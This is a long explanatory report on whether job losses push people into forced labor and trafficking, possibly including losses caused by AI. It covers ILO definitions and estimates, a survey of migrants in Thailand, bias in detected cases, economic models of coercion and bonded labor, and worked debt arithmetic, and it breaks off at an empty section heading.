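# Job loss, forced labor and human trafficking: the evidence and what it implies for AI

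## Forced labor, trafficking and how they are counted

Forced labor is work that a person has not freely agreed to do and does under threat of a penalty. Human trafficking is recruiting, moving or holding people, by force, fraud or abuse of their vulnerability, in order to exploit them. International treaties prohibit both. The most widely used estimate, from the International Labour Organization (ILO, the UN agency for work) and two partners, is that 27.6 million people were in forced labor on any given day in 2021.

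Poverty and a lack of decent work appear in almost every account of why people end up in forced labor. It is less clear whether suddenly losing work, as in a mine closure or a wave of layoffs, also leads people into forced labor. That question matters more now that artificial intelligence may cause large job losses. The answer depends heavily on what researchers count as forced labor and how they find people whom employers want to hide.

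### What the terms cover

The legal definition of forced labor, from a 1930 ILO treaty (Convention No. 29), covers work that is involuntary and exacted "under the menace of any penalty". Work is involuntary when the worker has not given free and informed consent, for example if a recruiter lied about the job or an employer imposed hours the worker had not agreed to. The penalty can be violence, confinement, a confiscated passport, withheld wages or a threat of deportation. Coercion can push someone into a job, make them do tasks they never accepted, or stop them from leaving.

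A recent American lawsuit alleged forced labor among people who had been detained by the government over their immigration status, not lured into work by a recruiter. The former detainees accused the GEO Group, a private prison company, of making them work under threat for as little as $1 a day. The company settled the decade-old case just before trial, as Freedom United reported in *Former ICE detainees win settlement in decade-old forced labor case* (2026), so no jury ruled on the claim.

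Trafficking has a separate definition, from a UN protocol adopted in 2000 and known as the Palermo Protocol. It requires an act (recruiting, transporting or harboring a person), a means (such as force, deception or abuse of a vulnerable position) and a purpose, which is exploitation. For anyone under 18 the means are irrelevant. Suppose a recruiter promises a laid-off garment worker a hotel job in the capital, intending to hand her to a brothel, and police stop the car on the way. That is trafficking, although she has crossed no border and nobody has yet exploited her. Trafficking often ends in forced labor, but nobody knows how far the two populations overlap, according to the ILO, Walk Free and IOM's *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* (2025), the methodology report behind the 27.6 million figure. (Walk Free is a human rights group. The IOM is the International Organization for Migration,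 the UN's migration agency.)

Debt bondage is forced labor in which a debt keeps the worker from leaving. For example, a man borrows $300 from the owner of a brick kiln and works there to repay it, but the owner keeps adding charges so that the balance never falls. The global surveys count a worker as bonded if an employer or recruiter makes them work off a debt against their will and under threat, or manipulates the debt to hold them in work they did not choose. An ordinary loan, even a burdensome one, does not qualify. The man is also a trafficking victim if a broker brought him to the kiln by lying about the terms.

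"Modern slavery" is an umbrella term whose meaning varies. In the global estimates, it covers forced labor and forced marriage, so a girl whose parents marry her off against her will is counted in modern slavery but not in forced labor. Headlines such as UN News' *50 million people in modern slavery* (2022) therefore describe a much larger group than people in forced labor, the group relevant to this report.

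The hardest distinction to make is between forced labor and work that is merely bad. Interviewers for the global surveys asked people how the employer kept them from quitting, and reviewers then read the answers one by one. The reviewers recorded no penalty if someone described overtime without a threat, or late wages with no sign that the employer was using the delay to pressure them. They also recorded none if someone said they stayed because of poverty or a lack of food. But if someone said they would be fired, the reviewers treated this as a threat of dismissal, which can count as a penalty.

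Under this definition, a layoff that drives a thousand people into miserable, badly paid work does not put any of them in forced labor unless an employer or recruiter also coerces them. Hunger alone does not count as coercion, though it may make people much easier to coerce.

### The global estimates

As of early December 2026, the ILO, Walk Free and IOM have published no global estimate of modern slavery newer than the 2021 figure. Their September 2025 report explains the method behind the existing numbers, and Walk Free's *Global findings* still gives 49.6 million people in modern slavery. Of these, Walk Free's *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery* counts 27.6 million in forced labor and 22 million in forced marriage.

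The original 2022 report divided its forced labor total into 17.3 million people in labor exploitation by private employers, 6.3 million in forced commercial sexual exploitation and 3.9 million in work imposed by states. According to Chronicle India's summary, *Global Estimates of Modern Slavery*, Asia and the Pacific accounted for 15.1 million, more than half of the total, and 11.8 million of those in forced labor worldwide were women and girls. There were 4.1 million in Europe and Central Asia, 3.8 million in Africa, 3.6 million in the Americas and 0.9 million in the Arab States. The Arab States had the highest rate, about 5 per thousand people, but that estimate rests on surveys in only three of the region's countries. Among adults in private labor exploitation, about a third worked in services other than domestic work, 19% in manufacturing, 16% in construction, 12% in agriculture and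 8% in domestic work.

These numbers come mostly from a prevalence survey, which asks a sample of the population about forced labor, whether or not any authority knows of it. The polling company Gallup interviewed 77,914 people in 68 countries, starting in 2017. Forced labor is rare enough that a normal national sample of about 1,000 would find only a few cases, so interviewers also asked about each person's spouse, parents, siblings and children. The survey therefore covered 628,598 people, of whom 2,990 were adults who had experienced forced labor exploitation in the previous five years.

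Asking people about their relatives may miss cases of forced labor. People reported 15.6 cases per thousand for themselves, but 3.1 per thousand for siblings and 1.6 for their children. They may not know what happened to their relatives, or they may overstate their own troubles. ILO, Walk Free and IOM gave self-reports three quarters of the weight, which is simply the midpoint between giving them all the weight and giving them the same weight as reports about relatives.

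The surveys count everyone who was in forced labor at some point in five years, but the published figure is the number in forced labor on a single day. The first is converted to the second using the average time people spend in forced labor. If five people are in forced labor at some point during a period, each for an average of 60% of that period, then an average of three are in forced labor at any one time.

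Countries without surveys are a bigger problem. The 68 national surveys cover about 37% of the world's population. There was none in China, and the team discarded its data from India and Pakistan as too fragile. To fill the gaps, the team used a statistical model based on each country's region and number of migrant workers. They tested the model by leaving out one surveyed country at a time and predicting its figure. The typical error was 94% of the average country figure, though the world total changed by only about 1%. So the method may be adequate for a global estimate, but it is close to useless for telling whether forced labor rose in a particular country after its factories closed.

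Even the global estimate is less certain than its published range suggests. The range for adults in labor exploitation, 15.6 to 16.4 million, is narrow partly because it leaves out the sampling error of the national surveys and assumes that the model is right. The surveys also excluded displacement camps and countries in severe conflict, where many people have just lost their livelihoods. They found too few cases of sexual exploitation and child labor to use, so the researchers scaled up from the files of victims whom aid organizations had assisted. In those files, there were about 77 women in forced commercial sexual exploitation for every 100 women in other forced labor. For men, the ratio was about 5 to 100. This part of the prevalence estimate therefore has the same biases as the case records.

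Comparisons over time warrant even more caution. Freedom Collaborative's *The number of people in modern slavery has increased to 50 million* repeats the headline figure that forced labor rose by 2.7 million between 2016 and 2021. ILO, Walk Free and IOM call such comparisons "somewhat hazardous" because the method and the set of countries both changed. Using the old method and countries, they estimate that 13.0 million adults were in labor exploitation in 2016 and 15.2 million in 2020, a rise of 2.2 million (they print 2.7 million, apparently a subtraction error). The rise may well be real, but two estimates five years apart cannot link it to any particular shock. Memory also makes the timing less certain, since people dated three quarters of the cases they reported from the past five years to the most recent year.

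### A closer look: migrants in Thailand

A survey of one group of workers in one place can collect more detail. For *Study on Safety, Health, and Labor Exploitation Risks* (2022), Jackson, Liu and colleagues interviewed 1,282 migrants from Myanmar and Cambodia in Greater Bangkok, Rayong and Samut Sakhon. The charity International Justice Mission commissioned the study from NORC, a research institute at the University of Chicago.

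Nobody has a list of such migrants to sample from at random, so the team used respondent-driven sampling, in which participants recruit one another. Charities and community leaders helped find 322 starting participants, or "seeds", spread across nationalities, sexes and industries. After the interview, each person could name up to seven other migrants, and the team invited at most three of them, chosen at random. Each invitation carried a coded coupon that linked the newcomer to the recruiter. Participants received small gifts, such as rice or cooking oil, for taking part and for recruiting. People with many acquaintances are more likely to receive a coupon, so the team gave them less weight in the analysis.

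About 17% of respondents met the ILO definition of forced labor in their current job. The definition requires both involuntary conditions and a penalty or the threat of one. Between 26% and 31% reported involuntary conditions, depending on whether compulsory employer housing counts as a violation in construction and fishing, where it is the norm. About 19% reported a penalty or the threat of one. That leaves 9% to 14% of respondents who worked under conditions they had not accepted but faced neither a penalty nor the threat of one, so their work is classed as bad but not forced.

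Fewer than 3% of workers reported physical or sexual violence or threats of it, while 22% said that quitting before the end of a contract would bring serious financial, legal or reputational consequences. About 43% had borrowed to get the job, but only 0.4% reported debt bondage, meaning that they had to work for little or nothing to repay an employer or agency. Fishing had the highest rate of forced labor, about 24%, compared with 15% in factories, but the fishing figure is based on only 110 people.

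The 17% does not represent all migrants in Thailand, because the team picked the three areas deliberately. Workers whose employers confine them are the least likely to receive a coupon, and a month of fieldwork missed many fishermen on long voyages. Both gaps probably lower the estimate. Referral chains need to be long for the sample to stop depending on the choice of seeds. Here there were only about three recruits per seed, so the charities' contacts still shape the sample, which could bias the estimate in either direction. The study also had no earlier round, so it cannot show whether forced labor rose or fell when the pandemic shut workplaces.

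### Why recorded cases can mislead

Most research on economic shocks uses detected cases instead, because these exist for many places and years. A case is detected when a police officer, labor inspector or aid worker meets someone and records them as a victim. The count therefore depends on how actively these people look for victims. For example, one police action, Operation Global Chain, identified more than 2,000 victims in 59 countries, as INTERPOL reported in *Over 1,000 arrested in global crackdown on human trafficking networks* (2026).

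Few workers report mistreatment on their own. In the Thai survey, 13% said they had experienced or seen unfair or illegal treatment by an employer or recruiter, and only 18% of them had reported it to the authorities. Most of those who had not reported it did not know whom to contact or feared retaliation.

The number of recorded cases equals the number of victims times the share who are detected. Suppose a recession raises the number of victims in a region from 1,000 to 1,200, while budget cuts lower the detection rate from 10% to 7%. Recorded cases then fall by 16%, from 100 to 84, even though the number of victims has risen by 20%.

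The UN Office on Drugs and Crime (UNODC), which gathers national counts, reported in 2026 that the number of trafficking victims detected worldwide was about the same in 2024 as in 2022. Convictions rose by 24% over the same period, which UNODC reads as a sign that authorities have become better at detecting and prosecuting cases, according to Xinhua's *UN agency urges technological adaptability to combat human trafficking* (2026). If so, trafficking could have fallen even though the count stayed flat. Detections of men were 62% higher in 2024 than in 2019, according to the UNODC release that Desdemona Despair reprinted in *UN report* (2026). Part of that increase may reflect new attention to crimes with many male victims, such as forced work in online scam compounds.

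Sexual exploitation made up 40% of detected victims in 2024 and forced labor 38%, whereas the global estimates have nearly three times as many people in private labor exploitation as in sexual exploitation. The categories do not match exactly, but a gap this wide suggests that authorities find victims of forced labor less often than victims of sexual exploitation. Changes in definitions also affect the counts. Freedom United reported in *Scammed migrant worker pushes UK to change modern slavery policy* (2026) that, after a care worker from Pakistan took legal action, the British government is to start treating the financial exploitation of migrant workers as a form of modern slavery. Recorded cases in Britain could therefore rise even if employers' behavior stays the same.

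The COVID-19 pandemic suddenly put many people out of work, and it showed how hard it is to tell whether forced labor has risen or fallen. Aid organizations that share case files registered an average of 1,377 adults a year in forced labor exploitation in 2017–2019 and 877 a year in 2020–2021, a fall of 36%. Registered cases of adult sexual exploitation fell 77%. But lockdowns also kept those organizations from reaching people they would normally have found. The number implied by surveys fell too, from 19 million adults before the pandemic to 11 million after it began, but the later surveys covered different countries and were done by telephone instead of in person.

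Some of the decline was probably real. Of 239 people who said their forced labor had ended in 2020, 77 gave the pandemic as the main reason. Some others whose situation had improved credited the shutdown of their industry, and a few said labor shortages had given them more bargaining power. Others said the shortages had made employers work them harder. The ILO, Walk Free and IOM conclude that the decline reflects both true reductions and changes in measurement, but they do not try to separate the two.

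### What it takes to show that a shock caused a change

A rise in cases after a layoff is weak evidence that the layoff caused it unless there is a comparison group of similar places or people the layoff did not affect. The job losses should also have a cause outside the local area. If a factory closes because the area was already becoming lawless, the lawlessness may also have caused the forced labor. Job losses from a drought or a collapse in a world price are better to study because local employers and traffickers do not cause these events.

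Economists use three main designs, often in combination:

- **Fixed effects** compare each place with itself over time, which removes anything permanent about it, such as a chronically weak police force. Adding an effect for each year removes whatever hit all places at once.
- **Difference-in-differences** subtracts the change in places that the shock missed from the change in places that it hit. If cases go from 100 to 130 in mining districts and from 100 to 110 elsewhere, the estimate is 20 extra cases, provided that the two groups would otherwise have moved in parallel.
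- **Shift-share** designs multiply a place's earlier dependence on an industry by what later happened to that industry nationally or worldwide. If copper employs 30% of workers in one district and 5% in another, a 40% price fall gives them exposures of 12% and 2%, and the researcher checks whether forced labor rose more in the first. This fails if copper districts were already on a different path for other reasons.

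None of these designs corrects for a detection rate that changes with the shock. In the region above, victims rise to 1,200 while recorded cases fall to 84. If a neighboring region stays at 1,000 victims and 100 cases, difference-in-differences estimates an effect of minus 16 cases, although the shock added 200 victims. Fixed effects would account for a detection rate that was always low, but not one that dropped because the mine's closure emptied the local budget. The estimate can also be too high if a disaster brings in aid workers who find victims nobody had looked for before.

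Researchers can partly guard against this by checking whether inspections, police budgets or aid programs changed at the same time as the shock. They can also date cases by when exploitation began, rather than by when an organization first met the victim, which may depend on when police carried out a raid. The World Bank and IOM study of commodity prices draws on files of victims whom the IOM had assisted, and such files can record both dates. Victims who are never found are still missing from the data.

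## How job loss changes an employer's power to coerce

A worker who has just lost a job has less to fall back on, so an employer's threat that would once have sent them looking for other work may now make them stay. But employers will not necessarily use more force. They may need less if people are desperate enough to accept anything, and they have little reason to pay for guards if nobody is buying what the workers produce.

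The standard economic model of labor coercion is from Acemoglu and Wolitzky's *The Economics of Labor Coercion* (2011). In the model, job loss affects coercion by changing what the worker could get by refusing or leaving (the "outside option") and the value of what the worker produces for the employer.

### How much force an employer buys

The model starts with an employer and a worker who have already met. Events then run in this order:

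1. The employer chooses an amount of coercion, g, at a cost of ηχ(g). Coercion here includes guards, confiscated identity documents and friendly courts as well as actual weapons. Each extra unit costs more than the last. The number η (eta) captures how expensive coercion is in general, which depends largely on the law and its enforcement.
2. The employer also offers a contract, with a wage if the work succeeds and a punishment if it fails.
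3. The worker accepts or refuses. A worker who refuses gets ū − g, which is the outside option ū minus the harm the employer inflicts before the worker gets away.
4. A worker who accepts chooses how much effort to make. Effort, a, is the probability that the work succeeds, and it costs the worker c(a) in toil. Success yields output x, which the employer sells at price P.

In equilibrium the worker accepts, so the employer pays for the ability to inflict g but never has to use it. This fits the legal definition of forced labor fairly well, since the penalty only has to be threatened.

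The employer faces two constraints. To get effort a, the worker's payoff after success must exceed the payoff after failure by c′(a), the cost of a little more effort. With a smaller gap, the worker would slack off. The contract must also be at least as good for the worker as refusing. If u is the wage after success, the payoff after failure is u − c′(a), and the worker accepts when

a·u + (1 − a)(u − c′(a)) − c(a) ≥ ū − g.

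The employer pays no more than necessary, so the two sides are equal, and rearranging gives

wage after success = (1 − a)c′(a) + c(a) + ū − g.

The terms containing *a* compensate the worker for effort, and ū compensates them for what they could have had elsewhere. Each unit of coercion lowers the wage by one unit.

That saving only matters when the work succeeds, because the employer pays no wage for failure. One more unit of coercion therefore saves a on average. It costs ηχ′(g), the price of the last unit bought, so the employer keeps buying until

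a = ηχ′(g).

This is why coercion and effort rise together. Suppose a threat lets an employer cut the wage for successful work by $1. The threat saves the employer 20 cents on average if the work succeeds one time in five, and 50 cents if it succeeds half the time. Employers who want hard work pay that wage more often, so they gain more from coercion.

Acemoglu and Wolitzky conclude that coercion rises when Px − ū rises, that is, when the value of a success grows relative to the worker's outside option. They call the part that works through Px the labor demand effect and the part that works through ū the outside option effect. The outside option effect leads employers to use more force on workers with poor alternatives, even though workers with good alternatives are harder to keep. A worker with poor alternatives is cheaper to employ, so the employer demands more effort, has to reward success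 more often, and gains more from each threat.

### A worked example

Let the cost of effort be c(a) = 2a² and the cost of coercion χ(g) = g²/2, with η = 1. The last unit of coercion then costs g, so the condition above becomes g = a. Substituting this and the wage into the employer's profit gives (Px − ū)a − 3.5a² + 2a³. Profit peaks where

6a² − 7a + (Px − ū) = 0.

The equation has two solutions. The smaller one maximizes profit and the larger one locally minimizes it, so the smaller one is relevant. The table shows what happens when the worker's outside option halves, first with the value of output unchanged and then with that value falling too.

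| Situation | Px | ū | Coercion (g) | Wage after success | Worker's payoff (ū − g) |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Before the job losses | 1.9 | 0.4 | 0.283 | 1.09 | 0.12 |
| Outside option halves | 1.9 | 0.2 | 0.345 | 1.00 | −0.14 |
| Outside option halves and output loses value | 1.6 | 0.2 | 0.256 | 0.84 | −0.06 |

Job loss raises coercion only if demand for the coerced work holds up. In this example, halving the outside option alone raises coercion by 22%. If the value of output also drops from 1.9 to 1.6, coercion ends up below where it started. The break-even value is 1.7, a fall of about 11%, because Px − ū is then 1.5, as it was at the beginning.

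A worker can be worse off even when the employer uses less coercion. In the last row, the employer coerces less than at the start, but the worker's payoff has fallen from 0.12 to −0.06, because losing the alternatives hurts the worker more than the lighter coercion helps. Average pay can also rise while the worker becomes worse off, so an inspector who looked only at payslips could be misled. In the middle row, the wage for success is lower, but the worker succeeds more often, so average pay rises by about 12% while the worker's payoff falls sharply.

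A shock could also make coercion easier, for instance if a mine closure empties the budget that paid for police and labor inspectors. Cutting η by a fifth, with everything else as in the first row, raises coercion from 0.283 to 0.381, a larger increase than halving the outside option produces. These numbers are invented, so only the direction of each effect carries over to real workplaces, but studies of job losses should also examine what happened to enforcement.

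### When many people lose work at once

So far, P and ū have been fixed. Job losses across a whole district can change both, partly through what other employers choose to do.

Laid-off workers may move into industries that use coercion. Those industries then produce more, which lowers the price of their output and makes each worker less valuable to coerce. Acemoglu and Wolitzky show that extra labor raises coercion if it reduces the value of workers' alternatives by more than it reduces the value of what they produce. Suppose a car plant closes near orchards that sell fruit on the world market. The laid-off workers have fewer alternatives, but the price of fruit barely changes, so the model predicts more coercion in the orchards. If the price of fruit collapses instead, orchard workers may lose their alternatives, but their employers also gain less from coercing them, so coercion could rise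 or fall.

Coercion by one employer also makes it easier for others. A worker who escapes might find a free job, or might end up with another coercive employer. If the chance of the second outcome is γ, then

ū = ũ − [γ/(1 − γ)]G,

where ũ is the payoff in a free job and G is the average level of coercion in the industry. With a one-in-five chance of landing with another coercive employer, every unit of coercion in the industry takes a quarter of a unit off the worker's outside option. If layoffs make free jobs harder to find, γ probably rises as well, though the model treats it as given.

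Employers also have to pay for some forms of coercion, such as building a fence or bribing local officials, before they know how many workers will turn up. In an extension of the model with this timing, the effective cost of coercion is η divided by the probability of finding a worker. If that probability doubles from 40% to 80%, the effective cost halves. Plentiful labor therefore encourages this kind of investment, even if it doesn't change the price of output.

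### Serfdom and the Black Death

Economic historians have debated the opposite shock, a shortage of workers, for decades. Domar (1969), in *The Causes of Slavery*, proposed that scarce labor leads to serfdom. If land is free and farming needs little capital, hired workers must earn at least what they could make on their own farms, which leaves nothing for a landlord. Free land, free peasants and landlords who do not work therefore cannot all coexist. A government that wants to support a class of landlords has to stop peasants from moving.

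Domar's main case was Russia. The state needed a large army but could not pay for it out of taxes, so it gave its servicemen land. But peasants were leaving for newly conquered territory in the east and southeast, and landowners competed fiercely for those who remained. Russian peasants were free before 1550 and had become serfs a hundred years later.

The Black Death fits this account badly. The plague of 1348–49 made labor much scarcer in western Europe, yet serfdom declined there afterward. The neo-Malthusians, historians such as Michael Postan who explained economic change mainly by population, explained the decline by saying that empty farms and urban workshops gave serfs somewhere else to go. Domar conceded that his hypothesis was of little help here. For England he resorted to a political explanation, suggesting that landowners who had lost many peasants wanted free movement while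 those who had lost few opposed it.

Robert Brenner rejected both accounts in *Agrarian class structure and economic development in pre-industrial Europe*, which criticized explanations of long-term change based on population and trade. His best evidence was that labor became scarce across the continent after the plague, but serfdom declined in the west and intensified in much of the east. Replying to his critics in *The Brenner Debate* (1985), he argued that the same trends had led to very different results because property structures and balances of class power differed.

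Acemoglu and Wolitzky offer a way to reconcile these positions. In the west, labor scarcity raised peasants' outside options more than it raised the value of their output, so coercion fell. In the east, towns were few and weak, so peasants gained little from scarcity, while western demand for eastern grain kept the value of their work high. Their explanation is plausible, but they fit it to outcomes they already knew. It is also consistent with much of Brenner's argument, because lords and governments helped decide whether a peasant could reach a town.

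Klein, Ogilvie and Edwards (2021) provide a better test in *Was Domar Right?*, which holds politics fixed by comparing serf villages within Bohemia, now part of the Czech Republic. A 1757 tax register records how many days of unpaid labor each of more than 11,000 villages owed its landlord. The average village owed 27 days a week in total. They measured labor scarcity by the amount of farmland per household. Since something else about a village might affect both its land and its labor dues, they focused on 5,199 villages that they could trace back to 1654, and used only the variation in 1757 farmland per household that the 1654 land figures predicted.

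Scarcer labor did mean more coercion. Where land per household was lowest, 10% more land per household raised coerced human labor by just under 4%. The effect shrank as land became more plentiful and was roughly zero in the 5% of villages with the most land per household. The effect was at least two and a half times as large for work that included the serfs' draft animals. The main weakness is that the method assumes no omitted factor had already shaped both land and labor dues before 1654.

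I would be wary of inferring from Bohemia alone that mass unemployment reduces coercion by making labor plentiful. Landlords there controlled whether serfs could leave, so a labor shortage could do little to improve serfs' outside options.

A layoff also differs from a change in population, such as a plague, because it removes jobs and leaves the workers behind. The employer who might coerce them can need labor as much as before, like the orchards near the closed car plant. The closer historical parallel would be a town that shut its gates to runaway serfs while grain prices stayed high. Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model predicts more coercion in that case, as common sense would suggest. They also cite British prosecutions of workers under the Master and Servant Acts as evidence for the labor demand effect.

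### Bonded labor and missing credit

The worker in Acemoglu and Wolitzky's model accepts a job because of a threat. Many bonded laborers instead start by taking an advance from an employer and agreeing to work it off. Genicot (2001) showed in *Bonded Labor and Serfdom* that the availability of such contracts can destroy a better option for workers. Opponents of a ban can therefore be wrong when they say that it would only take away the best option of people who have very few.

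In Genicot's model, peasants earn nothing in the lean season and a wage at harvest. They cannot save, so they have to borrow to eat. A local lender has no collateral to seize and can punish default only by refusing future loans. A landlord can also advance food in the lean season, but is much surer of being repaid, because the peasant has to work for the landlord at harvest.

Without bonded labor, a peasant who owes a lender money at harvest time repays, because default would mean going hungry every lean season from then on. If a landlord will take defaulters as bonded laborers, the peasant has much less to fear from default. The lender foresees this and refuses to make the loan. The landlord only has to offer terms good enough to make default tempting, and once the lender has withdrawn, bondage is the peasant's best remaining choice.

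Genicot gives an example with a harvest wage of 2. The landlord provides bonded peasants with 0.88 per season. If the government bans bonded labor, they can borrow about 0.95 in the lean season at 11% interest and repay it from the harvest. Their lifetime utility is −1.28 with bondage and −0.54 without it. Genicot describes this as a 137% reduction, but percentage changes in logarithmic utility mean little. The loss from bondage is equivalent to consuming about 7% less every season, which is serious for someone near subsistence but much smaller than 137% suggests.

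A ban on bondage may not help peasants if harvest wages are very low, because lenders may refuse them credit whether or not bondage is legal. Bondage also does not crowd out credit if the landlord cannot commit to decent terms for defaulters. Peasants would expect the landlord to exploit their lack of alternatives, so they would repay the lender, and the option of bondage would never make them worse off. But landlords might pay borrowers to default, in which case credit disappears again.

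Job loss could make the low-wage case more common. When wages fall, repaying a loan takes a larger share of a worker's income, so lenders have more reason to expect default. A ban on bonded labor may therefore help workers least just after a shock, unless someone also restores their access to credit or income.

In a 1982 case that Genicot quotes, India's Supreme Court defined forced labor more broadly than the ILO does. It held that anything that deprives a person of alternatives and compels them to take one course of action can count as force. Hunger after a layoff might qualify under that ruling, but it does not under the ILO definition, so a rise in bondage that people enter out of hunger could go largely unrecorded.

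Employers can also worsen workers' alternatives through politics. *Outside Options, Coercion, and Wages* (Dippel, Greif and Trefler) models plantation owners who lobby the government to evict and jail small farmers squatting on land, so that fewer people can make a living outside the plantations. The paper studies 14 sugar islands in the British West Indies from the end of slavery in 1838 until 1913. In settings like this, employers partly determine the value of workers' alternatives (ū), so a fall in ū is not an outside shock.

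### When force is unnecessary

Domar argued that coercion can become pointless when workers are desperate. As population grows and wages fall toward subsistence, a free worker costs little more than a slave and is probably easier to manage. Landlords can then live off rents without forcing anyone to work. This seems to contradict the prediction that worse outside options lead to more coercion.

The disagreement stems largely from assumptions about punishment. Acemoglu and Wolitzky assume that the employer can punish a worker for poor results at no cost. They acknowledge that without such punishments a worker might accept the job willingly, so the employer would have no use for threats. Suppose that in the worked example the employer can still harm workers who refuse or escape, but cannot punish those who stay and fail. With Px at 1.9, halving the outside option from 0.4 to 0.2 now lowers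 coercion from about 0.25 to 0.08. Once the outside option falls below about 0.11, the employer uses no coercion.

An employer who cannot punish failure must pay for success to get any effort, and that pay makes the job worth something to the worker. The employer then needs threats only to cover the gap between the job and the worker's better alternatives. Job loss shrinks that gap by making the alternatives worse. If the employer can also punish failure, the job can be made much worse than any alternative, so there is always a gap for threats to cover.

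It is unclear which version describes modern forced labor better. In the survey of migrants in Thailand, far more workers expected serious consequences for quitting early than reported violence or threats of it. That looks more like punishment for leaving than for poor work, although employers can also punish poor work by docking or withholding pay. Where employers hold people captive and beat them for missing targets, the original model seems more accurate. In an ordinary factory or farm that pays badly and confiscates passports, layoffs elsewhere might leave workers with so few other jobs to go to that the employer no longer needs the passports to keep them.

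Acemoglu and Wolitzky's predictions also depend on the employer's need to motivate workers. In their model, if an employer could observe effort perfectly and dictate it, coercion would not depend on the worker's outside option or the price of output. The predictions should therefore apply best to work where effort is hard to observe.

A rise in coercion in the model also doesn't necessarily mean that more people are in forced labor. In the example, the force used against one worker rises by 22%, but a prevalence survey would count that worker as one person in forced labor both before and after. The count rises only if employers who used no coercion start to use it, or if those who already used it obtain more workers.

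Acemoglu and Wolitzky partly address the first possibility. They add a fixed cost of coercing anyone, such as the risk of breaking the law, and find that an employer is more likely to use coercion when output is more valuable or the worker's alternatives to the job are worse. But each employer in the model has at most one worker, and they say their analysis of the slave trade doesn't cover how many people are coerced.

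*Essays on the Economics of Slavery and Serfdom* (Willert 2022) models how many people are enslaved when employers search for victims among workers who differ in vulnerability, depending on factors such as education, family background and wealth. In the model, more people are enslaved when there are more would-be exploiters per worker, and fewer when labor protection is strict and the chance of detection is high. A wave of layoffs would presumably make more workers vulnerable, and so make victims easier to find. How many of these workers end up in forced labor would then depend on who reaches them first and on the terms on which they borrow or travel to find work.

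## Debt, recruiters and risky migration after a loss of income

Families who lose an income usually try remedies that are cheaper and easier to undo before they turn to a labor broker or take a loan or job that could trap them.

Suppose a quarry worker with a wife and three children loses his job, and the family at first lives on its savings. Nobody is coercing him, but his ability to turn down a bad offer depends on those savings, which shrink every week.

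A worker who borrows after losing his income can still work where he likes if the lender is a relative or a regulated bank. He may lose that freedom if he borrows from an employer, or from a contractor who supplies workers to one. *Worker Debt and Inequality* (Polanco Leal, Sémpére and colleagues, 2021), a review of research on supply chains, concludes that the risk of forced labor is especially high when workers owe money to someone who directly controls their working conditions. It describes tea plantations where employers failed to provide the medical care they owed their workers, lent them money at high interest and deducted the repayments from their wages. More than half of the tea workers had gone into debt, and 59% had no savings.

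Next the family sells its motorbike and goats. This raises cash once, but the family can no longer offer them as collateral for an ordinary loan. The only willing lender may then be one who accepts future work as repayment, like the landlords in Genicot's model.

The eldest daughter then leaves school. If she works on the family's plot, that may be child labor, but no outsider is coercing her. If a broker places her in a stranger's house to exploit her, that is trafficking even without force or deception, because she is under 18. If the people in that house threaten her to keep her working until her parents' debt is paid, she is in forced labor.

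Finally, her father accepts an advance from a recruiter for a job far away. If the job is worse than promised, he has no savings to pay for the trip back, nothing left to sell and a debt to a lender at home. Real families may skip some of these steps or take them in another order, but each step makes the next offer harder to refuse.

### What families do when a harvest fails

The best evidence on children's work comes from Kagera, a farming region in Tanzania. *Do Households Resort to Child Labor to Cope with Income Shocks?* (Beegle, Dehejia and Gatti, 2002) uses a survey of more than 800 households there, each interviewed up to four times between 1991 and 1994. The survey recorded how much of its harvest each household had lost to insects, rodents, fire and other calamities, and how many hours each child had worked in the past week, including chores. Children aged 10 to 15 worked 21 hours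 on average.

Children worked more after a crop loss. The paper reports that a loss one standard deviation larger raised their hours by 10%, but its regression table implies an increase of about 1.4 hours, which is closer to 7%. Comparing each household only with itself at other times implies an increase of about 4%. That comparison is more convincing, because careless farmers might both lose more crops and value school less.

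The effect was larger in households that owned no durable goods, such as radios or bicycles. After losing at least a tenth of the value of their crop, these households increased children's working hours by 12%, compared with 4% in households with a typical amount of such goods. Beegle and colleagues interpret durable goods as a sign of access to credit, since 80% of local lenders required collateral. Owning more of these goods could also mean that a household was richer. The result held when they controlled for cash and land, but it was no longer statistically significant when they also allowed the effect of the crop loss to vary with cash and land.

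*The Impact of income and non-income shocks on child labour* (Bandara, Dehejia and Lavie-Rouse, 2015), a later study of Tanzania, found that crop shocks raised the probability that a girl would quit school by more than 70%. Having a bank account reduced boys' labor and girls' housework, but household assets did not cushion the shocks. In both studies, lost crops led to more work for children and access to finance probably helped, but the findings differ on whether household assets did.

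Very little of this work was forced labor. More than nine in ten children in the Kagera sample had worked in the past week, whether or not their household had lost crops. They mostly worked on the family farm or did chores, and few had paid jobs. The studies show that families without credit work more when they lose income, but not that anyone outside the family takes advantage of this.

Adults who lose work also borrow more. In a 2020 survey of garment workers, cited in a review by Polanco Leal and colleagues, more than 60% had borrowed money, and average household debt had risen 16%, from $1,835 before the pandemic to $2,125. The survey had no comparison group of workers unaffected by the pandemic. According to the review, workers' debt often but not always leads to forced labor, and researchers need to study more closely when it does.

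### When a debt stops shrinking

Suppose the quarry worker borrows $2,000 at 3% interest a month to take a job abroad, with $1,600 going to the recruitment fee and $400 to travel. His employer deducts $120 a month for a bed and food, and his family needs $100 a month. The rest of his wages goes to the lender.

Interest in the first month is $60. The debt therefore shrinks only if his wage is more than $120 + $100 + $60 = $280. In general,

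break-even wage = deductions + money the family needs + (monthly interest rate × debt).

| Monthly wage | Left for the lender | What happens to the $2,000 debt |
|---|---|---|
| $400 | $180 | Repaid in 14 months, for about $2,470 in total |
| $300 | $80 | Repaid in 47 months, for about $3,750 in total |
| $280 | $60 | Stays at $2,000 |
| $260 | $40 | Grows to about $2,280 after a year and $2,690 after two |

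If the recruiter promised $400 and the employer pays $300, a quarter less, the worker needs more than three times as long to repay the debt. At $280, he would never repay it. At $260, he could keep the debt from growing only if his family lived on $80 a month instead of $100.

The employer can produce the same result without changing the wage. Charging another $20 a month for the bed raises the break-even wage by $20, as much as adding $667 to the debt would. A limit on recruitment fees would reduce the starting debt, but an employer who can set the deductions could still keep the worker from repaying it.

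A debt becomes debt bondage only if the employer or recruiter uses it to hold the worker. If the man can move to a factory that pays $400, he is not bonded, even if his debt never shrinks. Debt bondage was rare among the migrants surveyed in Thailand, although many had borrowed to get their jobs.

Some recruiters make it hard for workers to leave, even without threats. Polanco Leal and colleagues describe intermediaries who call their placement fees "loans" and collect the worker's salary from the employer. The worker can go months with little or no pay, which leaves no money for a ticket home.

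### Who can afford to leave

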